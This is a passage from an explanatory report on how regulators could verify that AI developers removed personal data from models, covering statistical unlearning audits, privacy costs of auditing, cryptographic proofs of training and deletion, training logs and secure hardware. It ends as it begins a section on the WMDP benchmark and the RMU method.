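The user then runs a standard hypothesis test on the count. The null hypothesis is that the service deleted the data, so the pattern works only at a low rate *q*, roughly the rate of lucky guesses. If the service kept the data, the pattern works at a much higher rate *p*. The user picks a threshold between the two rates. With *q* at 10%, *p* at 80% and 30 queries, a user who complains only after at least 15 successes would wrongly accuse an honest service about once in 30 million tests and miss a dishonest one about once in 20,000. The experiments in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), an earlier version of the same paper, kept both error rates below 0.001 with 30 queries when 5% of users took part and each marked half of their data.

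These error rates are far lower than those in the Pythia and OLMo 2 experiments, and users need only black-box access. But users must plant their marks before training, so the method can't help Ines with a page that a developer has already copied. They also need a good number of marked records and control over the labels, whereas a chatbot developer collects text from the web. If many people plant deliberately wrong labels, the model could get worse for everyone else.

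The bigger weakness is that the test checks for the mark, not the data. If the service retrains from scratch without a user's records, the effects of the marked and unmarked records disappear together, but approximate unlearning doesn't guarantee this. *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models can lose planted marks much faster than they lose what they learned from the genuine records. A dishonest service could also look for suspicious patterns and remove only those. *SMS* instead hides a user-specific mark inside each genuine record without changing its label, and trains the model to learn the record and the mark together. This worked with both exact and approximate unlearning on three datasets. However, the service has to build the marking into its training, so the method relies on the company being honest during training, even if it might cheat later when someone asks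 for deletion.

### France's PANAME project

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, is trying to turn privacy tests into a software library that companies and regulators can share. It launched the project, PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), in June 2025 with the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital platform experts at PEReN, and IPoP, a publicly funded privacy research project. The CNIL intends the library to help assess whether a model processes personal data. Its announcement, *PANAME* (2025), links the project to the European Data Protection Board's opinion on when a model counts as anonymous.

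In March 2026 CNIL invited organisations to try the library. According to its call, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), the library will test whether data can be extracted from a model or people in it re-identified. These tests are probably a better focus for someone like Ines than membership alone, since a successful extraction shows a concrete harm and doesn't depend on a disputed false-positive rate.

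A shared library would make it harder for developers to choose whichever test makes their model look best, and easier for regulators to compare results. But it can't supply a close reference model or a fair set of non-members, and regulators would still have to weigh a clean result against how often the test misses texts that were in the training data. To measure that, a regulator could ask the developer to run the same tests on texts that are definitely in the training data. If the tests detect only 4% of those, their failure to detect Ines's page is no reason to believe that the developer removed it.

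## Testing whether an unlearning method worked: two auditing tools of 2026

Membership inference can provide evidence that a developer trained a model on a text. A developer that claims to have removed a text usually admits it trained on the text but says its unlearning method has since erased the text's influence. The regulator needs to know whether that method works. In mid-2026, two research teams presented tools for testing this. Both teams worked with small models that they could train many times, which no auditor can do with a commercial chatbot.

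### The guarantee and its lower bound

Some approximate unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee, and researchers call these methods certified. The guarantee uses the two numbers epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), which limit how well any test can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Let U be the model that the method produces and R a model retrained without the forget set. Both are partly random, because training is. The guarantee holds if, for every set S of possible models,

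Pr[U in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in S] + δ,

and if the same is true with U and R swapped. Delta is a small allowance for rare exceptions. When it is zero, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. That factor is about 1.1 for an ε of 0.1, about 2.7 for an ε of 1, and about 22,000 for an ε of 10. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained. If ε is 1, no test can make the auditor more than 73% sure that it was unlearned. If ε is 10, a test could make the auditor almost certain, so a certificate with a large epsilon is worth very little even if it is correct.

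An auditor can use this definition to catch a false claim. Suppose it has a test that flags models that seem to be unlearned rather than retrained, and let S be the set of models the test flags. Pr[U in S] is then the true-positive rate, here the share of unlearned models that the test flags. Pr[R in S] is the false-positive rate, the share of retrained models that it flags by mistake. If the guarantee holds, the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. Rearranging this gives

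ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

If the test flags 30% of unlearned models and 1% of retrained ones, and δ is close to zero, ε must be at least ln(30), or about 3.4. A developer that claimed an ε of 1 would be wrong, because with that ε, a test that flags 1% of retrained models could flag at most 2.7% of unlearned ones.

The auditor can only estimate these rates, so it has to allow for sampling error. Suppose it made 100 models of each kind, and the test flagged 30 of the unlearned models and one of the retrained ones. With 95% confidence intervals, the true-positive rate could be as low as 21% and the false-positive rate as high as 5.4%, so the auditor can claim only that ε is at least 1.4. With 10,000 models of each kind and the same percentages flagged, it could claim that ε is at least about 3.2. Without the confidence intervals, an auditor that happened to get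 no false positives would divide by zero and report an infinite ε for a method that might be good.

### Guessing what a model forgot

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) presents a tool that gets much more evidence from each run. The researchers set aside a pool of data and divide it into batches. In each run, they choose half of the batches at random, train a model on those batches plus the data to be kept, and then use the unlearning method to remove the chosen batches. The auditor then guesses from the resulting model which batches they chose. If the method worked perfectly, the model would contain no information about the choice, and the auditor could do no better than chance.

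The auditor first practises on runs where it knows the answer, and it may skip the batches it is least sure about. It also knows the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, which few real attackers would know. The researchers then rule out, with 95% confidence, the values of ε that would make the auditor's score too unlikely. They halve the resulting bound because two unlearned models can each differ from the retrained standard by ε, and so from each other by 2ε. Because the test compares unlearned models with each other, the auditor never has to train a model without the whole pool.

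A simple yes-or-no test needs a huge number of runs to show that epsilon is large. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that even an error-free test gave a lower bound of zero with ten runs. In experiments on simpler models with 200,000 test points, the lower bounds on epsilon levelled off at about 10.2. An auditor that makes guesses about thousands of batches in each run can establish a much larger epsilon with far fewer runs.

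The main experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and the text of Shakespeare's plays. The image pool held 4,500 photographs, a tenth of the training data. For Shakespeare, the researchers trained a model to predict the next character of text and put the lines of 33 of the 300 roles in the pool.

Two certified methods passed the audit on the photographs, but the researchers did not test them on Shakespeare. Model clipping takes noisy training steps while keeping the weights within a fixed range, then trains further on the data to be kept. Its lower bound was about zero in every setting. Rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier version of the model, continues training without the forget set, and adds noise at the end. Its lower bounds were higher but still consistent with its guarantee.

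Methods without a valid guarantee mostly did much worse. The Hessian-based method estimates how the forget set influenced the weights and reverses that influence. Forget-set ascent trains the model to do worse on the forget set and then trains it on the remaining data, while plain fine-tuning only does the latter. The lower bounds on epsilon were:

| Method | CIFAR-100, pool chosen at random | CIFAR-100, pool mostly from separate categories | Shakespeare |
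|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Forget-set ascent | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |

An epsilon of 142.5 provides practically no guarantee, because it allows some outcomes to be e^142.5 times (a 62-digit number) as likely after unlearning as after retraining.

The Hessian-based result is probably the most useful one for regulators, because the method does have a certificate. The certificate's proof assumes a convex training problem, meaning roughly that the error has a single lowest point. Some simple statistical models meet this condition, but neural networks don't. A developer could cite the proof in good faith and still be wrong about its own model, so a regulator should ask for the proof's assumptions as well as its epsilon.

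A fourth method alternates ordinary training steps on the kept data with steps that undo learning on the forget set. On photographs from separate categories, the method's bound was zero with one ordinary step between undoing steps, 18 with two and 66 with four. A developer that reports only the method's name therefore gives the regulator very little information.

These results call for caution for two reasons. Koloskova and Koyejo helped develop model clipping, one of the methods that passed, so an independent test would be useful. The tool's main calculation also assumes that delta is exactly zero, but most certificates allow a small delta. In the setting used for the methods without valid guarantees, allowing a delta of even one in ten billion makes the calculation meaningless. A developer whose method has such a certificate could argue that a bound of 142.5 doesn't formally contradict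 it, but would still have to explain how the auditor guessed so well.

### Google's relative test

The other tool starts from a standard statistical method, the two-sample test. An auditor collects outputs from unlearned models and from retrained ones, and measures the distance between the two collections. The auditor then pools all the outputs, splits them at random into two new groups and measures the distance between those, repeating the random split many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, the auditor concludes that the two kinds of model differ. When they don't differ, the test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size.

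*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) presents more sensitive versions of this test. One uses a distance called the hockey-stick divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are within a chosen epsilon of each other, so an auditor can use it to test a developer's claimed epsilon directly.

When they tried the tests on unlearning, however, they found a problem with the standard itself. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, and used four methods to make it forget ten randomly chosen photographs. As a check, they also retrained models from scratch without those photographs, but with half as many training steps or a different batch size. These models cannot contain anything from the ten photographs. The two-sample test flagged them anyway, because changing the training settings also changes a model's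 outputs.

The models do differ, so this is not a statistical mistake. But the difference has nothing to do with the forgotten photographs, and a regulator that relied on the test could punish a developer that had kept its promise. Ribero and colleagues also cite a recent proof that methods which adjust a finished model, without information about the path its training took, cannot in general match a retrained model. A sensitive enough test would fail all such methods under the strictest standard.

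The proposed solution is a three-sample test that adds the original model to the comparison. The auditor measures the unlearned model's distance from the retrained model and from the original. The test flags a failure only if the unlearned model is significantly closer to the original than to the retrained one. It uses a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, because its statistical behaviour in three-way comparisons is already known. The table gives the share of repeated tests that flagged each method.

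| Method | Two-sample, ε = 0 | Two-sample, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained, half the steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained, other batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

The two-sample figures are for the hockey-stick version of the test. Pruning removes some of a network's connections, selective synaptic dampening weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, and the random-label method trains the model on the forgotten photographs with arbitrary labels. Google Research's own account, *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), reports that none of the approximate methods met the strict two-sample definition. That is true when ε is zero. When ε was 0.1, the hockey-stick test never flagged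 the random-label method but always flagged the model retrained with half the steps, which is nearly the opposite of what a regulator would want.

Both retrained models and the random-label method passed the three-sample test, and the other three failed. But the researchers used simplified versions of the unlearning methods, and they warn against using the results to rank the methods for practical use. A regulator therefore could not reject pruning in general because of this table. If a developer's careful version of pruning failed a real audit, though, the developer could not dispute that result by pointing to the simplified versions used here.

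The relative test is also lenient. If the distance between the original and retrained models is 10, an unlearned model at a distance of 5 from each would normally pass, even though it might retain much of what it was supposed to lose. And because the test starts from the assumption that unlearning worked, a small or noisy sample favours the developer. A regulator could reverse this by requiring the developer to show that its model is significantly closer to the retrained model than to the original, perhaps by a stated margin.

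### Why passing is weak evidence

Both tools can disprove a claim but not prove one. A lower bound of 80 on epsilon rules out an epsilon of 1 at the chosen confidence level. If the lower bound is zero, the true epsilon could be zero, or it could be 80 but the auditor's test was too weak to detect it.

The results for model clipping show how large this gap can be. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested the method at claimed epsilons of up to 100,000, using six batches of 750 photographs and 100 runs, and got a bound of about zero throughout. By their formula, perfect guesses in every run would have given a bound of only about 3.2, so the audit could not have disproved any higher claim. The guesses were close to random, which is encouraging, but the main reason to trust the method is still its mathematical proof. For the methods without valid guarantees, the auditor guessed about single photographs,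 and the highest possible bound was about 1,000. The researchers used larger batches for the certified methods to make their effects easier to detect, but this makes the two sets of scores hard to compare.

A pass on one dataset may also be weak evidence that a method works on another. Forget-set ascent had a bound of 0.17 on Shakespeare and about 80 on the photographs. A developer that tested only on Shakespeare could have reported an excellent result for a method that fails badly on the photographs.

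In *SMI*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of treating a failed membership test as proof of forgetting. Such a test sorts records into members and non-members of the training data, but an unlearned record is neither, because the model first learned from it and then received an update in the opposite direction. The test may label it a non-member only because it no longer looks like an ordinary training record. This is a good reason to compare unlearned records with the same records in a retrained model, not just with unrelated data.

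Sun and colleagues propose an alternative that takes less compute because it requires no extra models. It uses the model's internal features for known training records, known outside records and unlearned records to estimate what proportion of the unlearned records resembles outside records. But it treats the unlearned records as a mixture of the other two groups, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that unlearned records differ from both. It also requires white-box access.

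A model can retain knowledge internally even when its outputs suggest that the knowledge is gone. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unseen Threat* that an unlearned model may still recognise slightly altered versions of the forgotten data when a retrained model does not.

### The privacy cost of an audit

An audit based on a model's outputs can also reveal whose data is still in the training set. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) considers an auditor that follows the rules but is curious about the data, and a developer that may carry out only part of the required update. The paper proves that, for convex models, an auditor relying on general queries cannot reliably catch such a developer without learning something about the people whose data remains.

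The argument depends on how training records shift the weights. Removing the forget set shifts them in one direction, and including another person's record also shifts them in some direction. If the two directions overlap, a query that is sensitive to the first shift is also sensitive to the second. To choose queries that avoid this, an auditor would have to know whose records remain, which it isn't supposed to know.

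In a large dataset, with a fixed number of queries, the leak about a given record is at least about

κ × (1 − α − α′),

where α is the chance that the audit passes a developer that unlearned only partly, α′ is the chance that it fails an honest one, and κ measures the overlap, capped at 1. The leak is the auditor's advantage over random guessing, expressed as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate of its best guess about whether the record is in the training data. For small removal requests, Tang and colleagues found that κ was at least 0.2 for the most exposed records. If both error rates are 5%, the leak is then at least about 0.18. An auditor who starts with even odds would guess correctly about 59% of the time instead of 50%.

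Most records in the experiments had almost no overlap with the forget set, so the privacy risk falls on a few people. The risk is larger when the forgotten data is all of one kind. If an auditor checks whether a developer removed Ines Moreau's page, the people most exposed might be other patients who wrote similar posts on the same forum. Those patients didn't complain, and anyone who learns that their posts are in the data could infer that they are ill.

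Adding noise to the model's answers doesn't solve the problem, because it protects the remaining people only by making the audit less accurate, and the auditor can make up for the noise by asking more questions. Larger forget sets do help, because κ falls roughly with the square root of their size.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but Tang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained 128 networks on shopping records and 32 on photographs. With ten randomly chosen queries, the auditor could easily detect a developer that had done only a tenth of the unlearning, but more queries also revealed more about the retained records. For a large chatbot, the leak about a typical page is probably small, because even strong membership tests work poorly on single texts. This also makes it hard to check whether the developer removed Ines's page.

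Some audits compare the model before and after unlearning, which may increase the privacy risk. *TAPE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) bases its audit on the difference between the two versions, so the auditor doesn't have to take part in the original training. But *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone who can query both versions learns more about the retained data than from either one alone. Google's relative test also needs the original model. Unlearning can expose people even without an audit. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (Gu, He and Chen, 2025) found that most existing methods do not satisfactorily protect people's privacy.

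A regulator can reduce the danger by giving only a few auditors access, binding them to secrecy and publishing only the result. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) makes a technical proposal along these lines. It does not cite Tang and colleagues, and it addresses a different leak, in which the public finds out what a developer removed. This is a real concern, because *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning leaves detectable traces in a language model's behaviour.

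Tiwary and colleagues separate what the developer can measure from what the public can observe. With both the original and the unlearned model, the developer can measure how much less likely the forgotten text has become. If the difference is too small to serve as evidence, they first train the unlearned model further, until each token of that text is, on average, about 400 times less likely than before, while leaving other texts roughly unchanged. They then hide the difference from users. The original model drafts each answer, and the system compares the draft's probability under the two models. If it is much lower under the unlearned model, the system rejects the draft and generates another without the offending words.

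On a benchmark of questions about invented authors, most of the 11 unlearning methods tested already left clear evidence, so only a few needed the first step. The full system improved average protection against outsiders. It worked less well on news articles, where the average score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell from 0.569 to 0.380. The system had trouble distinguishing the forgotten articles from similar ones.

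The larger problem for a regulator is that the original model, with everything it learned from the removed data, still writes the answers. The unlearned weights that the developer shows as evidence are only used to check the drafts, so in practice the method is an elaborate output filter. The developer also calculates the evidence itself, and may have trained the model to score well on that measure. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained the weights might use the deliberate difference to extract the deleted data, so the method would be dangerous for models that anyone can download. The method also does not fix the leak that Tang and colleagues described, because an auditor could still learn about the people whose data remains.

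### The missing comparison model

Each of these tests requires a good deal of cooperation from the developer. The auditor needs the forget set, so someone has to keep the data until the audit is over. For Google's relative test, the developer must also supply the original model and at least one model retrained without the forget set. To account for the randomness of training, the auditor needs several of each.

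Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit doesn't need the retrained model, but it needs many more runs of training and unlearning. They used 60 runs for each unlearning method that lacked a valid guarantee. For model clipping, their procedure calls for 50 practice runs for each of the 20 ways to choose three of six batches, plus 100 test runs, or 1,100 in all. At €100 million per training run, the 60-run audit would cost about €6 billion.

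Training even one comparison model is usually unrealistic when auditing a frontier model. Sun and colleagues point out that it costs as much to train as the model under audit, and Tiwary and colleagues treat the retrained model as a research reference that is impractical for actual use. A developer that had trained such a model would also have little need for approximate unlearning, because it could release that model instead.

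The comparison takes less computation when the data entered late in training. If a developer used customers' conversations only to fine-tune a finished model, it can go back to the version saved before fine-tuning and repeat that stage without one customer's data. A regulator could reasonably require developers to keep such versions. Keeping them wouldn't help with Ines's page if the developer used it in the main training run.

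For data from the main training run, the most realistic option is probably to test the unlearning method on a much smaller model with a similar design. A regulator could reject any method that fails there, which would exclude some poor methods at an acceptable cost. A pass would be less informative, because a good result on a small network may not carry over to one thousands of times larger. The Hessian-based method's guarantee did not carry over from convex models to a small neural network.

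An auditor also has to know that the comparison model was trained without the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that different datasets can produce the same model, so an auditor cannot tell from the weights alone whether the data was used. If a developer trained a second model on Ines's page and claimed the page had been left out, the supposedly unlearned model could match it closely and pass.

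## Cryptographic proof that data was removed

The weights of the model under audit don't record which data produced them either. Thudi and colleagues explain that each training step depends on the average effect of a small batch of records, and that different batches can have almost the same average effect. Training with Ines Moreau's page can therefore lead to the same weights as training without it.

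A developer's only auditable claim about removing data is that it ran a particular removal procedure correctly. Thudi and colleagues compare a model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one asks for theirs back, the builder could hand over an unused brick from the other friend and leave the castle unchanged. Nobody can tell from the castle whether that counts as returning the brick, because it depends on what the builder did. Even with certified unlearning methods, someone still has to check that the developer used the method, because the certificate only describes it.

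This is mainly a problem with dishonest developers. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that, under certain assumptions, a randomly drawn record is extremely unlikely to have the same effect as another unless someone has engineered the data. But a regulator can't assume honesty, so it needs evidence about the process, and the strongest such evidence is a cryptographic proof.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

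A commitment is a short fingerprint of some data, usually a hash, that the developer publishes before anyone asks about the data. Outsiders can't read the data from the fingerprint, and the developer can't later find different data that matches it.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a computation was correct without revealing the private data that went into it. To make one for training, the developer writes the whole computation as a list of equations, with at least one for each operation, such as 3 × 4 = 12. It then encodes the equations so that two polynomials are identical exactly when every equation holds. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the auditor compares them at one random point out of about 10^75, a false proof has at most about a one in 10^69 chance of passing. Added randomness hides the private values. In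 practice, a hash of the developer's commitments usually supplies the random point, so the developer can't choose a point where two different polynomials agree.

### One record through the protocol

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2025) combines these tools into a protocol for deletion requests. Suppose a developer uses it for a small model trained on four records, from Ines, Karim, Lucie and Paul.

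The developer and the users first agree on a training algorithm and an unlearning algorithm. The developer then starts two empty lists, one for training records and one for removed records. It publishes commitments to the two lists, the untrained model and any information the unlearning algorithm will need later.

When the four records arrive, the developer hashes each one together with its owner's identifier. It combines the first hash with a fixed starting value and hashes the result, then combines that result with the second record's hash and hashes again, and so on through the list. The last hash is the list's fingerprint, and changing any record would change it. The developer then trains the model and publishes new commitments, along with a proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the listed records, that none of them is on the removed list, and that the removed list hasn't changed.

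Ines now asks the developer to delete her record. The developer runs the unlearning algorithm and moves her hash from the training list to the removed list, leaving three entries on the training list and one on the removed list. The developer publishes commitments to both lists and to the updated model, with a proof that it made exactly these changes and that the new model came from the agreed algorithm.

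Ines also gets a proof that her record is absent from the training list, which works by showing that it is on the removed list. She combines the starting value with her record's hash and checks that the result matches the published fingerprint. If Paul's record joins the removed list later, she also needs his hash to combine with her result. The developer's other proofs establish that the two lists share no entries, so her record can't be on the training list. She learns nothing about other people's records except their hashes.

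The removed list can only grow, so if the developer tried to train on Ines's record again, it couldn't produce a valid proof for that round. But someone has to check the proof for every later round, and Ines may well lose interest after a month. The protocol relies on most users being honest and continuing to check, or on an auditor they trust to do it for them, which could be a regulator.

The proofs have to start with the first round of training. If the developer proved only the deletion, Ines would have to trust its account of what the original model was trained on. The protocol therefore can't be used for a chatbot that a developer has already trained without making commitments.

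### The cost of a proof

Eisenhofer and colleagues mostly tested linear regression, one of the simplest models. They used 100 invented records of ten numbers each. Proving the training took four and a half minutes, and checking the proof took just over a minute and a half. Proving the removal of ten records by full retraining took about five minutes. Two approximate methods reduced that to 138 and 53 seconds. The individual proof that Ines would receive took less than a second.

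They also proved the training of linear regression models on seven small public datasets of 88 to 554 records. Each proof took between 2 minutes 22 seconds and 13 minutes 36 seconds to produce. Their largest neural network had four hidden neurons, or about 50 weights. They did not report the size of the proofs. Another version of the same proof system reduced checking time to under a second, but proving the training then took about 34 minutes and each user needed eight minutes of one-off preparation.

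*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tests a system called Kaizen on a much larger model, an image classifier with ten million weights. Each step's proof incorporates the proof of the steps before it, so the final proof is 1.36 megabytes however long the training lasts. This seems to be the largest model for which anyone has shown how to prove a complete training process, although the reported time is for a single step. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving a step in under a second for another network of the same size, so proving time depends a good deal on the network's design and on what the proof covers.

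The largest language model used in a proof of training has 13 billion weights, but that proof, in *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers only one step of fine-tuning on one text. The step left the original weights fixed and changed only some small matrices added to them. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model. Their system instead proves how well a finished model scores on texts that the auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights.

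| Source | What the proof covers | Weights | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Full training on 100 records | About 50 | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Full training | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | 0.1 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | Up to 4 minutes, plus up to 9 minutes for commitments | Under 4 seconds |
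| Liang and colleagues | Main operations in scoring one text | 13 billion | 2 minutes | Under half a second |

Even at 22 minutes per step, proving 100,000 steps for the ten-million-weight network would take about four years. Llama 3 405B, a 2024 model, has roughly 40,000 times as many weights. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) repeated the fine-tuning test on a model with seven billion weights and found that proving a step took between 5,000 and 11,000 times as long as the step itself. If proving a three-month, €100 million training run took 10,000 times as long as the run itself, the proof would take 2,500 years on the same computers and cost €1 trillion. This is a crude estimate, but even if it is 100 times too high, the proof would cost €10 billion.

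The system by Liang and colleagues is much closer to practical use, but it proves only a model's loss on a given text and does not cover the training data. A regulator could send Ines's page to a developer that had already committed to its weights, and get a proof of the model's loss on the page without seeing the weights. That would stop the developer from inventing the number or swapping in another model. The regulator would still have to interpret the loss, though, and the Pythia experiments showed that the loss on one page reveals little.

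### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if computing became cheap enough for a chatbot developer to give Ines the full set of proofs, they would show only that the developer carried out the agreed unlearning algorithm, not that the algorithm works. One method that Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented, amnesiac unlearning, logs the change each record makes to the weights during training and later subtracts it. This doesn't remove the record's indirect effect on later training steps, so a developer could prove that it did the subtraction perfectly while the model still retained some of the record's influence. Statistical audits of the kind described earlier are therefore still needed to check the method, unless the developer retrains the model.

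The proofs also cover only the data the developer declared. They can't show that the developer has erased the forum page from its servers, where an engineer could still find it. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest adding a proof of secure erasure, but call that a difficult problem in its own right.

Copies within the declared data are probably the bigger problem for Ines. The protocol identifies a record by an exact hash of its contents and its owner's identifier. A copy listed under an archive site's name, a reply that quotes her number, a paraphrase of her post, and the same post with one comma missing all have different hashes, so they stay on the training list. Ines would hold a valid proof that her record is absent, but the chatbot might still give out her number. The protocol was designed for users who submit their own records to a service. It fits scraped web pages poorly because nobody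 submitted them and a single page can describe several people.

An auditor could reduce this gap by searching the committed dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which the developer first commits to its training data and weights and proves that the data produced the weights. Auditors can then choose calculations and request the results. A regulator could ask how many records contain Ines's number in any common format, and get a proven answer without reading the dataset. Writing a calculation that finds every paraphrase of her post would be much harder.

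The proofs also cannot rule out a second model. The developer could train one on the full dataset, publish no commitments for it, and use it inside the company or sell it to a business customer. A regulator would have to look for it the same way it would look for copies of a model that should have been destroyed.

Finally, Ines needs to know that the chatbot answering the public is the model in the proof. The developer can prove this for each answer, but generating the proofs can be slow. Xia and colleagues cite a system that took nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model, but they list a vendor's report of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. At that speed, a regulator could reasonably demand proofs for a random sample of answers from a mid-sized model. The developer mustn't know in advance which answers the regulator will pick, or it could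 use the proven model only for those.

### Training logs and partial re-running

A training log is a form of evidence that takes much less computation to produce. Thudi and colleagues describe a design called proof of learning, in which the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with the data and settings used between saves. An auditor loads one saved copy, repeats the next piece of training and compares the result with the next saved copy. The auditor accepts small differences because different chips round numbers differently, so the two rarely match exactly.

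A match shows that the logged data could have produced the next copy of the weights, but other data might have produced it too, so a log can't formally prove that Ines's page was absent. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a system of zero-knowledge proofs that includes defences against substituting other data for a removed record. More simply, the developer could sign each part of the log and send its fingerprint to the regulator on the day of the training. The developer then can't rewrite the log after Ines complains, and the signature makes it easier to hold the company responsible for a false entry.

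The auditor can save money by re-running only part of the training, but this is more likely to catch widespread cheating than a single false entry. Suppose a log divides the training into 10,000 segments. If the developer falsified 100 of them, re-running 300 chosen at random would catch at least one about 95% of the time. For a model that cost €100 million to train, that would cost about €3 million. If the developer falsified only the segment containing Ines's page, the same check would catch it 3% of the time. An auditor can search the whole log for her page fairly cheaply, but needs to re-run a segment to check that the data listed for it produced the weights.

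Xia and colleagues describe a related approach in which the developer commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning, and secure hardware later repeats a random sample of the calculations. They reported that the system added 11% to 36% to the training time. For a model with 14 billion weights, it stored between 179 and 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a billion examples would need roughly 90 to 150 petabytes, so a developer would have to discard most of the results soon after making them. The regulator would therefore need to choose its samples during training rather than wait for a complaint.

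Several companies could also run the same training and bring in a referee if their results differ. This works as long as one of them is honest. But each has to pay for the computation and have access to the data, and few developers would give a competitor their whole training set.

### Secure hardware and trusted authorities

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the computer's owner can't alter, then sign a statement of which program ran and what data it received. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that such hardware could replace the zero-knowledge proofs in their protocol. The program would do the training and unlearning and keep the two lists, and Ines would check the signature. Running the program this way is far faster than producing a cryptographic proof, so it is probably more realistic for a large model.

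In exchange, the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the isolated area. Eisenhofer and colleagues also mention limited memory and the difficulty of covering graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that secure hardware alone cannot settle disputes about which data a developer used. They propose that the developer commit to a list of data sources before fine-tuning and link each later proof to it. This helps only if the list is accurate and detailed enough for someone to find Ines's page in it.

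A different kind of scheme relies on an authority that holds secret information about the model. *TrustErase* (Hendrix, Russo et al., 2026) adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to an image classifier. The adapter is the product of three matrices, *B* × *C* × *A*. The developer trains *A* and *B* together with many versions of *C*, called passports. Each passport makes the classifier forget something different, such as all pictures of cats. To fulfil a removal request, the developer switches to the matching passport, which requires no retraining or access to the original data.

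Before releasing the adapter, the developer splits the passport into two factors and merges them into the other matrices to hide the passport from the public. An authority with the original *A* and *B* can recover the passport from the released adapter and check that it is close enough to the one the developer claimed. Hendrix and colleagues tested the method on three collections of small images and report that it makes a model forget data at least as well as leading alternatives do.

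The audit is quick, but it establishes only which setting the developer released. The developer trained *A* and *B* with all the passports at once, so pictures that one passport makes the classifier forget still influenced the matrices through the other passports. The result doesn't meet the retraining standard, and the developer can restore the forgotten ability by switching the setting back. If Ines's page had been in the data used to train the original model, its influence on those weights would also remain, because the method leaves them unchanged.

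## Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model: the WMDP benchmark

The removal methods described so far start from a list of records. A developer that wants a chatbot to be useless for building a biological weapon has no complete list of records to remove, and the model can infer dangerous knowledge from harmless texts, as in the earlier example of school chemistry. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that some proponents of unlearning simply assume that developers can also target topics such as synthetic biology for removal.

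The same problem arises with ordinary facts. If a model loses the fact that two people are siblings but keeps the names of their parents, it can work out the relationship. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) accounted for such connections and found that the usual tests often greatly overestimate how well unlearning works.

When a developer wants to remove a capability, the forget set is only a sample of texts that illustrate it, and those texts need not have been in the training data. The developer hopes the effect of unlearning them will extend to everything similar. An auditor has to find out whether it did, and how much effort someone would need to restore the capability.

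### The 2024 benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a public way to measure a model's dangerous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The final version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cyber security and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses would get about 25% right.

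A public test on how to build weapons would be dangerous, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about related or preliminary knowledge instead. They held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. One model scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions are a reasonable proxy. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because answering separate questions is much easier than planning and carrying out an attack.

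The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer works from. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text and normal ones for everything else. It does this by minimising

‖new activations on hazardous text − c × u‖² + α × ‖new activations on harmless text − old activations on harmless text‖²,

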